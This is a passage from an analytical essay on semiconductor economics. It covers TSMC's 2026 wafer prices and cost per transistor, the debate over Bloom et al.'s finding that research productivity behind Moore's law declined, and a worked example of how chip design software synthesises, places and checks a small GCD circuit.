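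董 reports that TSMC raised prices by up to 15% for certain 3 nm capacity in the second half of 2026, when AI companies wanted more than it could supply. That demand must explain the increase, because making a 3 nm wafer has not become more difficult. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise base prices on advanced nodes by 5–10% in 2027. Customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered will pay another 10–15%. An extra wafer takes the same processing as one in the original order, so this premium reflects scarcity. Prices are also rising on nodes as old as 28 nm. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) adds that some TSMC customers may have to pay in advance.

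Part of the increase comes from the factories' location, which would affect costs even if transistors had stopped shrinking. Seo (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, attributes the 2027 increases to AI demand and the cost of expanding overseas. AMD's chief executive has said that chips from Arizona cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan, according to EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025).

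The effect of technical difficulty is easiest to see in TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs. It fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2 nm chips. TSMC had forecast that 2 nm would lower the margin by 3–4 percentage points, partly offset by other factors. 2 nm brought in just 8% of wafer revenue that quarter, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. For that share to lower the overall margin by the forecast 3–4 points, the margin on 2 nm must have been roughly 40–50 points below the margin on everything else. Some of that gap should close as the new factories fill up and produce fewer faulty chips.

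TSMC's accounts do not support higher costs as the main explanation for its price rises, although EE Times presents the rises as forced by costs. Its gross margin rose from 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and has been above 66% in recent quarters, which would not happen if the company were only passing on higher costs. TSMC (2026) reports shipping 15.0 million wafers in 2025, counted as 300 mm equivalents, up from 12.9 million the year before. Dividing revenue and manufacturing cost by these shipments gives a 13% rise in revenue per wafer and only a 3% rise in cost per wafer. These averages cover every node, and customers were buying a larger share of advanced wafers. Fuller factories also held the cost down. Still, manufacturing cost explains little of the increase in revenue per wafer in 2025, although 2 nm had barely entered production by then.

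### From wafer to transistor

For a company that buys wafers, leaving aside what it spends on designing the chip,

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (good chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

Tom's Hardware uses the example of a 105-square-millimetre phone processor, 586 of which fit on a wafer. If 85% work, the buyer gets 498 good chips, which cost $40 each from a $20,000 wafer or $60 each from a $30,000 one. If the 3 nm version had 20 billion transistors, TSMC's announced density gain of 15% would fit 23 billion into the same area at 2 nm.

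| Case | Wafer price | Working chips | Transistors per chip | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm, earlier price | $20,000 | 85% | 20 billion | $2.01 |
| 3 nm, late 2026 price | $26,000 | 85% | 20 billion | $2.61 |
| 2 nm, 15% denser | $30,000 | 85% | 23 billion | $2.62 |
| 2 nm, 15% denser, more faulty chips | $30,000 | 70% | 23 billion | $3.18 |
| 2 nm, if it were 50% denser | $30,000 | 85% | 30 billion | $2.01 |

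When the wafer price rises by 50%, density has to rise by more than 50% for transistors to get cheaper. If the share of working chips also drops from 85% to 70%, density has to rise by more than 82%. At late 2026 prices, a 2 nm transistor costs about as much as a 3 nm one, and both cost 30% more than a 3 nm transistor did at the earlier price.

This is far from what the industry used to expect. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records a projection by Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, based mainly on the ITRS roadmap, that cost per transistor would fall by roughly 18% a year from 1999 to 2014. At that rate, the cost drops by a third every two years and reaches a twentieth of its starting level after 15 years. If the cost fell by a third from each node to the next, the 2 nm transistors in the table would cost about $1.35 per billion.

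Doering, like Burg and Ausubel after him, thought cost was likely to stop transistors from shrinking before physical limits did. He expected products with low sales to suffer first, because each design needs its own set of masks and mask prices were rising quickly.

### Has cost per transistor stopped falling?

Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. He ran a company that promotes stacking as an alternative to shrinking, so he had an interest in this result. Milind Shah of Google, which buys chips and had no such interest, later reached the same conclusion. In Shah's analysis, described in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, the usual 30% drop per node ended at 28 nm, and the cost has since been flat or slightly rising.

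Others put the turning point much later. EE Times describes 2 nm as the first major node at which cost per transistor rises. Bajarin finds the cost roughly flat, with marginal improvements, up to TSMC's N3E. After that it rises steeply in his model, reaching around $11 per billion transistors at A16, compared with about $5.40 at 5 nm. Much of the disagreement arises because the cost stopped falling around 28 nm but didn't clearly start rising until around 2 nm.

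Bajarin has more confidence in the direction of his curve than in its level. He models a very large AI chip, and a single defect can ruin more silicon on a large chip than on a small one. His model also depends on wafer prices, which include TSMC's profit. The rumoured price of an A16 wafer is $45,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. That is 50% more than a 2 nm wafer, but A16 is only 7–10% denser, so each transistor would cost 36–40% more. Some of that increase may reflect what buyers are willing to pay rather than what A16 costs to make.

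TSMC states in its annual report that A14 will significantly improve cost over 2 nm, but gives no figure. A14 increases density by about 20%, so its cost per transistor will be lower if an A14 wafer costs less than about 20% more than a 2 nm wafer. Even if TSMC's own cost per transistor falls, it could still charge its customers more per transistor.

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article raised a better objection by comparing two Intel desktop processors. The older one, made at 32 nm, had about one billion transistors and sold for about $450 in today's money. A recent one has an estimated 14 billion and sells for $420. By retail price, transistors became about 15 times cheaper during the period when their cost was supposedly flat. A retail price covers much more than silicon, and Intel may have accepted a thinner margin. But if cost per transistor had stayed flat, the silicon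 in the newer chip would have cost 14 times as much, which is hard to reconcile with a lower retail price unless silicon was a tiny part of the older chip's price. The same reader pointed out that 28 nm was also expensive when it was new. Comparing a new node with one whose factories have had years to improve makes the new one look more expensive than it will eventually be.

The retail comparison makes it doubtful that the cost per transistor has stayed strictly flat since 28 nm, though most of the evidence is consistent with a much slower fall than Doering's 18% a year. The case for a rise at 2 nm is stronger, and it does not depend on prices during the AI boom. If IBS is right about the two plants, the factory investment behind each wafer rose 40% while density rose 15%. Each 2 nm transistor then requires about 22% more investment than a 3 nm one, before TSMC adds any profit.

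AI companies are paying for that increase, though they did not cause it. Bajarin argues that without them, costs like these might have paused progress at the leading edge, or at least slowed it drastically, because few other customers earn enough from a faster chip to justify a more expensive transistor.

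## The research effort behind Moore's law since 1971

Estimates of the cost of a single node cover only recent generations, and they rise partly because engineers' pay rises. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers rather than dollars and found an 18-fold rise from 1971 to 2014, though the size of that rise depends heavily on whose research is included.

### Turning spending into researchers

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year (ln 2 ÷ 2) rather than measuring growth year by year. They based this on a Wikipedia chart of transistor counts, on which the points lie close to a straight line. Because they treat this constant growth rate as research output, an 18-fold rise in effort implies an 18-fold fall in research productivity. They consider this cautious, because any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

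To measure research effort, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom et al. starts with the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. It divides each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A 2021 critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, draws on the study's data files. It gives this income as $20,516 in 1976 and uses $90,276 for 2014. Research spending of $1 billion therefore counts as nearly 49,000 researchers in 1976 and about 11,000 in 2014.

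The study measures research effort in people because, according to the theory it tests, a constant number of people can keep up constant percentage growth. It divides research spending, including money for machines and materials, by the wage to get the number of researchers that money could have hired. Correcting only for inflation would not be enough, because pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy. Dividing by the wage also makes some allowance for talent, because if a company runs out of excellent engineers and hires weaker ones for less money, each of them counts as less than one full researcher.

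Several of the biggest research spenders made many products besides chips. To estimate their spending on chip research, Bloom and colleagues calculated the share of each company's US patents in H01L, the patent class for semiconductors. If a conglomerate spent $1 billion on research and 10% of its patents were in that class, they counted $100 million. The baseline estimate applies this rule only to conglomerates such as IBM, RCA, Toshiba and Samsung, and counts all research spending by specialists such as Intel. A "narrow" version applies the rule to every company. The choice greatly affects Intel's figure, because the semiconductor class accounted for 75% of its patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010.

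### How large the rise was

Bloom and colleagues report the baseline and five variants for 1971 to 2014.

| What counts as research effort | Rise in effort | Research productivity, change per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 |
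| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |

At the assumed pace, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times over these 43 years. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more researchers than the one before if the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 10% more if it rose 8-fold.

The newer firms counted at half weight include memory makers such as Micron and SK Hynix, whose patents may cover more than Moore's law. Counting these firms and the conglomerates at half weight makes the rise in research effort steeper, because the conglomerates did much of the research in the 1970s and a smaller share later. The adjustment therefore removes more from the start of the series than from the end.

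The Intel figure is poor evidence about how hard it is to shrink transistors. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. Any start-up that grows into a leader of its field will increase its research enormously, even if the field as a whole does no more than before.

The baseline estimate has changed a lot. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues reported a 78-fold rise in research effort ("more than 75" in the abstract) and a fall in research productivity of 10.1% a year. They left out conglomerates such as AT&T and IBM because they were still working out how to separate these companies' chip research from their other research. By September 2017 they had done this using patent shares, and the estimated rise had fallen to 18-fold, the same figure as in their published 2020 article.

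Intel's share of the estimated research total for 1971 was 2.7% in the draft and 0.4% in the later version, so the estimate must have grown roughly sevenfold as missing research was added. The estimate for 2014 grew by only about half. Bloom and colleagues say that missing research in the early years could make their findings misleading, and correcting one such error reduced their headline figure by a factor of four. Even on the most conservative measure, the increase in research effort fell from 25-fold to 8-fold. Effort still rose on every measure, but the 18-fold figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

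The choice of wage matters less. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate pay may rise more slowly than pay for a researcher of constant ability. To allow for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, added one percentage point a year to wage growth and found that research productivity fell by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%. Dividing by GDP per person instead of a wage gives a fall of 5.6% a year. Over the whole period, these rates correspond to falls of about 12-fold and 11-fold.

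### Why the figures already include better tools

The figures already include any help that engineers got from better computers and software. Splitting research productivity into two parts shows how much this leaves open:

growth rate = researchers × help from tools ÷ difficulty

Help from tools is the number of researchers with 1971 equipment who could do the work of one researcher with current equipment. Difficulty is the number of researchers with 1971 equipment that each percentage point of growth would require. Growth stayed constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so difficulty must have risen 18 times as much as the help from tools. The data fit equally well whether tools made no difference and the work became 18 times harder, tools doubled each researcher's output and it became 36 times harder, or tools raised output tenfold and it became 180 times harder.

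The study therefore cannot show how much tools helped, only that they helped too little to stop research effort from rising. Bloom and colleagues treat ideas from other fields the same way. An advance in materials science that improves chips appears in their data as higher research productivity.

Guzey and colleagues ask how anyone can account for the "self-reinforcing effect of Moore's law", since a modern chip factory could not exist without computers. They also find it inconsistent that the economists rejected a case study of gene sequencing, partly because cheaper computers had driven its progress, but kept Moore's law. This feedback is a good reason not to treat 18 as a measure of how much harder the physics became, but it does not cast doubt on the decline in research productivity. If computers made chip researchers more productive, the underlying work became harder by more than a factor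 of 18.

The study also combines process development and chip design. Three of its five largest spenders on the chip side in 2014, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, design chips and own no factories. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the study counts these three as 102,000 researchers in that year, and they describe this as a flaw because it is unclear what such companies contributed to Moore's law. It also shows that a large part of the measured effort is design work.

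This matters because output is measured only by the number of transistors. When designers arrange the same number of transistors into a faster or more efficient chip, their salaries raise measured effort without changing measured output. Companies without factories were far more important in 2014 than in 1971, so the 18-fold rise probably overstates the rise in process development. The narrow measure should come closer, because the H01L class covers semiconductor devices and ways of making them, while patents on processor architecture and software mostly belong to other classes. But patents are only a rough guide to spending, because some kinds of engineers patent far more of their work than others.

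Design software is even harder to find in the data. The sample consists of chip firms and equipment makers, with no separate category for companies that sell the software. The licence fees chip firms pay for it count as research effort if they are part of a research budget. Any benefit from the software appears only as part of the overall growth rate, so the 18-fold figure is consistent with either a large or a modest improvement in design software.

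### Percentage growth or absolute growth

Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on how one defines an idea. In 2014 chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers produced over a million times as many ideas, so research productivity rose 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, also questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

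Some improvements produce percentage gains. Guzey and colleagues give the example of a method that makes each transistor 10% smaller, so 11% more fit on a chip, however many it held before. Other improvements may add a fixed amount or less. In a reply published with the critique, the four economists say that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards.

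This dispute hardly matters to the question of whether doublings came to require more research, because chipmakers planned their nodes in doublings, and a doubling is a percentage gain. Guzey and colleagues accept that the form of an idea is irrelevant if the only question is whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. The 64,000-fold rise and the 18-fold fall measure the same history, the first in absolute terms and the second in percentages.

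The critique's objection to the constant 35% is stronger. If economists fix the growth rate in advance, their result depends only on the number of researchers, whatever the actual pace of progress. In Burg and Ausubel's series, the later doubling time for transistors per chip is 25 months, or 33% a year, which is very close to the assumed rate. Growth in transistor density slowed much more, from about 49% a year until the early 1970s to about 25% afterwards. With density as the output, research productivity would have fallen about 35-fold instead of 18-fold.

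Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that neither measure is right, because buyers want computing power and do not care how many transistors provide it. Microprocessor performance grew 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, then 23% a year, and only 9% a year from 2011 to 2014. The blog combines these rates with the economists' spending data and finds that the research cost of doubling computing power rose about 18% a year after inflation, or doubled roughly every four years. The next doubling of computing power would cost more than $100 billion.

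This change of measure strengthens the case for a decline, but the 18% is rough. Soft Machines used yearly data without smoothing and corrected for prices instead of wages, so the 18% is not directly comparable with the 6.8%. The performance series also covers only microprocessors, so it excludes the gains that Nvidia and others made with specialised chips. According to the blog, research spending levelled off around 2000, a few years before performance growth slowed. This may have contributed to the slowdown, but voltage also stopped falling in those years, which would have held back performance even if budgets had kept growing.

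In an appendix, Bloom and colleagues measure output without counting transistors. They use total factor productivity, which is the amount an industry produces from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. When they compared this output with research spending from five years earlier, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by 4.4–4.6% a year from 1975 to 2011, depending on which of two wages they used. That is slower than the fall in the Moore's law series, but it still means research productivity halved about every 15 years.

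### Other products and changes in talent

An engineer who had worked at two of the companies in the sample wrote to Guzey and colleagues that much of the companies' research had nothing to do with transistor density. Chip companies also develop sensors, amplifiers, radio chips and power supplies, many of which need their own manufacturing processes, where density hardly matters. Even the narrow measure includes this work, because the work falls into the same patent class.

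Guzey and colleagues use this argument in a calculation, which they describe as hypothetical, meant to show how easily the result could be reversed. They start with the narrow measure of research effort, which rose 8-fold. They then suppose that semiconductor research covers twice as many kinds of product as it once did, which leaves a 4-fold rise in research on density. A fourfold fall in the number of ideas per researcher, as talented people moved into software, would cancel that rise. If ageing companies also became half as good at turning ideas into products, the ideas themselves would have become twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues call it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant.

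Research on other products is a real problem for the study, but it could explain the whole 8-fold rise in effort only if the share of semiconductor research devoted to density had fallen to an eighth of its original level, for example from 80% to 10%. Hutcheson's estimate of the cost of developing a node, which leaves out sensors and power supplies, rises by nearly 30% per node. With two years between nodes and pay rising 4% a year, effort per node would grow by about 10% a year, faster than in the baseline. This is one analyst's estimate, but it makes it unlikely that other products account for most of the rise.

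The evidence on talent is mixed. The wage correction works only if pay follows ability, and Guzey and colleagues show that it often does not. Steve Wozniak earned about $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when he was designing the first Apple computers, only 22% more than the average graduate's income in the study. William Shockley, the highest-paid researcher at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, earned five times as much as the lowest-paid. If a few exceptional people produced most of the ideas, the industry could have lost them without a noticeable drop in its wage bill.

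Guzey and colleagues' fourfold figure has much weaker support. It comes from a long-term study of mathematically gifted young people, in which the most able 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those around the 99th percentile. Guzey and colleagues assume that the typical chip researcher's ability fell by half a percentile point between 1971 and 2014, but they have no data on whether this happened. The chance of ever obtaining a patent is also a poor measure of how many ideas someone has each year.

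Their last step does not belong in the calculation, because bureaucracy would explain part of the decline rather than make the measurement of it wrong. If bureaucracy makes large companies need twice as many researchers, then a doubling does take twice as many.

In their reply, the economists ask whether anyone believes that the number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. This is a fair challenge to the idea that effort did not rise at all, but their critics do not hold that view. The question also leaves open whether the true figure is closer to 18 or to 4. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, sides with the critics and calls for new indicators of research productivity, but adds no data on chips.

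### Missing and duplicated research

The sample includes only companies, so it omits chip research at universities and government laboratories. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation Addendum* (2020) estimates that the US government spent about $1.7 billion on semiconductor research in fiscal year 2019, plus $4.3 billion on related fields. By comparison, the 102,000 researchers at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia in 2014 correspond to about $9 billion in research spending. Public research is therefore too small to change the recent total by much.

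Research outside the sample could matter more for 1971, when the companies themselves spent far less. If it had equaled research inside the sample that year and never grown, total effort would have risen from 2 units to 19, or 9.5-fold instead of 18-fold. Public research has presumably grown since then, so the real correction should be smaller. Total effort would have stayed flat only if research outside the sample had shrunk by as much as company research grew.

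Duplication is another possible source of error. If two companies solve the same problem separately, the second solution adds effort but no progress. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues use as an example, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as an 8.7-fold rise. With a power of 1/2, which they consider extreme, it counts as a 4.2-fold rise. They argue that duplication matters most when a field expands suddenly, and that economists disagree about which power to use. One model uses a power above one because researchers can learn from each other.

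Duplicated research at the leading edge has probably become less common as manufacturers have dropped out. This alone should have raised research productivity, so the underlying work may have become harder than the measured decline implies.

The corrections have a much larger effect in combination. The narrow measure gives an 8-fold rise. Adding a percentage point a year to wage growth reduces this to 5.2-fold, and assuming that half of the remaining growth reflects other products reduces it to 2.6-fold. Allowing for duplication with a power of 3/4 leaves a rise of about 2-fold, or 1.7% a year. Effort per doubling still rises even though all of these choices favour the critics. Such corrections can easily make the decline in research productivity several times smaller than the headline figure, but eliminating it is hard without assuming a large fall in talent.

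### Newer evidence

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested the broader conclusion using US firms' patent and research spending records. Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which also supply most of the spending data in the Moore's law study. But when the researchers counted only breakthrough patents, or weighted patents by how often other firms cited them, it rose for listed companies too. They concluded that firms still find ideas as easily as before and that something else has slowed economic growth.

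Fort and colleagues' results cover the whole economy and do not contradict the finding for chips. Regulation or weak competition can prevent a good idea from raising a company's sales per worker, but they have less influence on how many transistors fit on a chip. Chip researchers could also obtain more patents per dollar while each patent contributed less to density. But the results do cast doubt on the step from "each doubling takes more researchers" to "researchers are running out of ideas".

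Fort and colleagues also give some indirect support to the argument about talent. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% at the start of the study period to 12% by the 2010s, while the share from information and professional service firms grew. That would fit with able researchers leaving industries like chipmaking, although patent shares do not show where the best people went. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who find that average research productivity falls when more people choose research over production, because people differ in research ability. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the fall is temporary.

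The Moore's law data end in 2014, and transistor density has grown much more slowly since. If output is measured by density, the slowdown to TSMC's recent pace would cut research productivity to less than a third of its earlier level, even if chipmakers had hired no more researchers after 2014.

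## How design software raises the output of an engineer

The figures on research effort don't show how much design software has helped. Following one small circuit from idea to factory shows how the work is divided between software and people.

The circuit finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. It is a standard example for OpenROAD, a free package of electronic design automation (EDA) software, meaning programs that carry out or check steps of chip design.

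### From specification to layout

The short specification calls for a circuit that takes two 16-bit numbers and outputs their greatest common divisor, at a given clock speed and within a given area and power. An engineer then chooses a method. The simplest is to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until they are equal. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6.

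The engineer writes this method as text at the register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a group of storage elements that take in a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. The text specifies each register's next value, for example that *a* becomes *a* − *b* whenever *a* is larger, but not the gates that compute it. A circuit that does one subtraction per tick is small, but it needs 65,534 ticks for the inputs 65,535 and 1. A circuit that divides instead needs far fewer ticks but many more gates. The engineer has to choose between them, and the later steps cannot correct a bad choice.

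After that, software does most of the construction, assembling the circuit from cells, which are ready-made layouts for single gates or storage elements, so the engineer never draws a transistor.

| Step | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | RTL text, cell library, clock period | Turns the text into gates and simplifies them | Netlist: a list of cells and their connections | Clock period; speed or small area |
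| Floorplan | Netlist, sizes of large blocks | Draws the outline, power lines and outside connections | Outline with empty rows for cells | Share of area to fill; positions of large blocks |
| Placement | Netlist, outline | Finds a position for every cell | Cell positions | How densely to pack |
| Clock tree | Positions of the registers | Adds amplifying cells so that ticks arrive everywhere at nearly the same time | Clock wiring plan | Acceptable difference in arrival time |
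| Routing | Netlist, cell positions | Draws wires on several metal layers | Complete layout | Which layers to use |
| Timing and layout checks | Layout, operating conditions, factory rules | Adds up delays and measures shapes | Lists of violations | What to change |
| Tape-out | Checked layout | Merges all shapes into one file | File for making the masks | Whether the design is ready |

VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD*, a guide from a university research group, records a complete run of this circuit on a 45 nm process. The steps after writing the RTL took 87 seconds, including 35 for placement, 46 for routing and less than one for synthesis. The engineer supplied the RTL, the clock period and a few settings, such as the share of the area to fill with cells, which was set to 55% to leave room for wiring and repairs.

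In OpenROAD's own test at 45 nm, the finished circuit has 368 cells covering 564 square micrometres. A signal leaves one register at a clock tick, passes through some gates, and must reach the next register before the following tick. The timing program adds up the delays along the way to find signals that arrive late. In this circuit, the slowest signal is 15 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) late.

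In OpenROAD's tutorial, a signal passes through five cells between two registers and, with a clock period of 0.3 nanoseconds, arrives 1.66 nanoseconds late. The software resizes cells and adds four more, but the signal is still late. Only a person can decide to accept a slower clock, so the user lengthens the period to 0.9 nanoseconds. After the software repairs the circuit again, the signal arrives 0.02 nanoseconds early.

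Corrections like this often mean going back several steps. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), a comparison of free and commercial software for particle-physics chips, counts them as "manual iterations", in which an engineer edits the constraints, scripts or floorplan and runs placement and routing again. OpenROAD's developers advertise a flow with no human involvement and report over 600 tape-outs. Those chips used 130 nm and 180 nm processes, so they are weak evidence about how much work remains on the most advanced processes.

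Verification tests whether the RTL text describes the right circuit, which none of the checks in the table does. It runs alongside the other steps. Engineers simulate the text with chosen inputs and compare the results with answers from a separate program. Two 16-bit numbers have 4.3 billion combinations, so trying them all at 1,000 a second would take 50 days. For two 32-bit numbers it would take over 500 million years. Engineers therefore pick inputs that are likely to expose mistakes. Zero is a good choice here because subtracting zero changes nothing, so the simple method would never stop. Other programs prove that a property holds for every input, or that the gates compute the same function as the text.

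*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle. If so, the steps that take 87 seconds for the small circuit are a smaller part of an engineer's job, and speeding them up further has a limited effect on total design time.

### Simplifying the logic

Synthesis software can start with a literal translation of the text, which is usually wasteful. Consider a piece of logic that outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs A, B and C are 1. Adders use it to work out the carry. Four input combinations give a 1, and a literal translation has one term for each:

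(not-A and B and C) or (A and not-B and C) or (A and B and not-C) or (A and B and C)

Forming the four terms takes eight two-input ANDs, joining them takes three two-input ORs, and inverting the inputs takes three NOTs, for a total of 14 gates.

Two terms that differ in only one input can merge, because that input makes no difference. For example, (not-A and B and C) and (A and B and C) become (B and C). Merging (A and B and C) with each of the other two terms as well gives

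(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

This takes three ANDs and two ORs, or five gates. Taking out C as a common factor leaves four:

(A and B) or (C and (A or B))

Having removed ten of the 14 gates, the software must build the remaining circuit from the cells in the factory's library. YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries* shows this step for a small counter and a library of only buffers, NOT, NAND, NOR and storage cells. A NAND gate outputs the opposite of an AND gate, and a two-input NAND takes four transistors.

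If the library also has a three-input NAND, the five-gate formula becomes four cells with 18 transistors, and every signal passes through two cells. The four-gate formula becomes five cells, also with 18 transistors, but its slowest signal passes through four cells. The formula with fewer gates therefore saves no transistors and is probably slower. The best simplification depends on what matters most to the engineer.

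Merging terms systematically finds the shortest formula of this kind for a small function, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. A function with 32 inputs has over four billion input combinations and can have more than 500 trillion merged terms. Synthesis programs therefore work on small pieces of a circuit. *OpenABC-D* (2021), a collection of synthesis results for training machine-learning programs, describes how synthesis programs store the circuit as a network of AND and NOT gates. A step called rewriting replaces a fragment that has a handful of inputs with a better equivalent. Another step, resubstitution, replaces a piece of logic with a signal already in the circuit that can serve the same purpose.

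Each step preserves what the circuit computes, but their order affects the result, so engineers experiment with sequences they call recipes. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) still describes current synthesis as a combination of such methods.

### Placing the cells

Placement programs arrange cells to keep wires short, since long wires slow signals and take up space. Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, have to go into a row of four slots spaced one unit apart. Two wires join A to B, one joins B to C, and one joins C to D. The program starts with the order D A B C and tries swapping neighbouring cells.

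| Order | Two A–B wires | B–C wire | C–D wire | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D A B C (start) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A D B C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| D B A C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| D A C B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A B C D (best) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Every swap makes the total longer, so a program that accepts only improvements gets stuck at 6. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, avoids this by accepting a worse arrangement with probability e^(−increase ÷ *T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At *T* = 1, it accepts an increase of one unit 37% of the time, and at *T* = 0.2, less than 1%. If it accepts A D B C, two more swaps reduce the total to 5 and then 4.

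This takes too many attempts for millions of cells, so many programs begin by treating wires as springs. Suppose A also has a wire to a fixed connection at position 0, and D has one to a fixed connection at position 5. The program minimises the sum of the *squared* wire lengths. At the minimum, each cell sits at the average position of whatever its wires lead to:

A = (0 + 2B) ÷ 3
B = (2A + C) ÷ 3
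C = (B + D) ÷ 2
D = (C + 5) ÷ 2

The solution is A = 1.11, B = 1.67, C = 2.78 and D = 3.89. Rounding to the nearest slots gives the best order, A B C D, without trying any swaps. Computers can solve millions of such equations quickly. On a real chip, the springs pull many cells into the same place, so the program has to spread them out, solve again, and then fit them into rows. Rounding then no longer guarantees the best arrangement. Some newer programs use machine learning for part of this work.

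### Why the software settles for good answers

A program can try all 24 possible orders of four cells, but it cannot try every way of placing the small circuit's 368 cells in 368 slots, because the number of ways has nearly 800 digits.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best placement or the smallest circuit. The number of possibilities alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since a million numbers can be ordered in an enormous number of ways and a computer still sorts them in about a second. Both design problems are NP-hard, which means that an efficient exact method for either one would also solve a huge class of other problems efficiently. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

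Even if someone unexpectedly discovered a faster exact method, it might still be too slow. If it needed a number of steps equal to the cube of the number of cells, 10 million cells would take 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps a second.

Design programs therefore rely on heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer but cannot guarantee the best one. The 2001 ITRS described them as an inherent part of design software. It also cited measurements in which the quality of commercial placement and routing results varied by 30% after changes that should not matter, such as renaming parts of the circuit. Because of this variation, an engineer with spare computers can run the same job several times and keep the best result. But the variation also makes it hard to predict early in a project whether a design will meet its targets.

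### Larger steps, finished blocks and copies

Design productivity rises when each line of code produces more gates. Computing *a* − *b* for 16-bit numbers takes roughly 100 gates, or 400 transistors. At Lattin's optimistic rate of ten transistors a day, one person would have needed 40 working days to lay them out. In RTL, an engineer types the subtraction in a few characters, and one more edit widens it to 32 bits, which doubles the number of gates.

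Some problems are also easier to solve at a higher level. In the 2001 talk *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Kahng gave power consumption as an example. Reducing it by moving cells and resizing wires is difficult. Stopping the clock in idle circuits is easier, and giving the whole system a sleep mode is easier still.

Describing a chip at a higher level can reduce the quality of the design because the designer has less control over the details. At the extreme, a company can write a program for a general-purpose processor and design no new hardware. ITRS estimated that custom circuits could perform 10,000 times as many operations per unit of energy as such processors. In 2001, software that generated hardware from descriptions above RTL had limited use because its results were poor. Smaller steps can raise productivity with little loss of quality, however. In Semiconductor Engineering's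 *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, an engineering director at Cadence, which sells design software, reported that a stricter design method raised productivity by 30–40% and increased area by less than 1%.

Reusing a block lets a team skip much of its design work. A supplier may deliver the block as RTL text, which the buyer can synthesise for a different process, or as a finished layout for one process. Suppliers also sell ready-made tests. A buyer who trusts the supplier's verification can concentrate on how the block works with the rest of the chip. Standard connections such as PCI Express have become so complicated that many companies no longer find it practical to design their own.

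A marketing manager at Synopsys, another software company, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2020 that a chip had about 20 blocks ten years earlier, of which perhaps half were reused. By 2020 it had 60, with 70% reused. On these round figures, the number of blocks tripled, but because more of them were reused, the number of new blocks rose only from 10 to 18.

The gain from reuse depends mostly on what remains to be designed:

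effort compared with designing everything = new share + reused share × cost of fitting in a reused block

If 70% of a chip consists of reused blocks, and fitting a block in takes a fifth as much effort as designing it, total effort falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the original, and output per engineer rises 2.3-fold. Even if fitting blocks in took no effort, output would rise only 3.3-fold. In practice, engineers have to connect the blocks, coordinate their clocks and resets, and check what happens when some of them switch off to save power.

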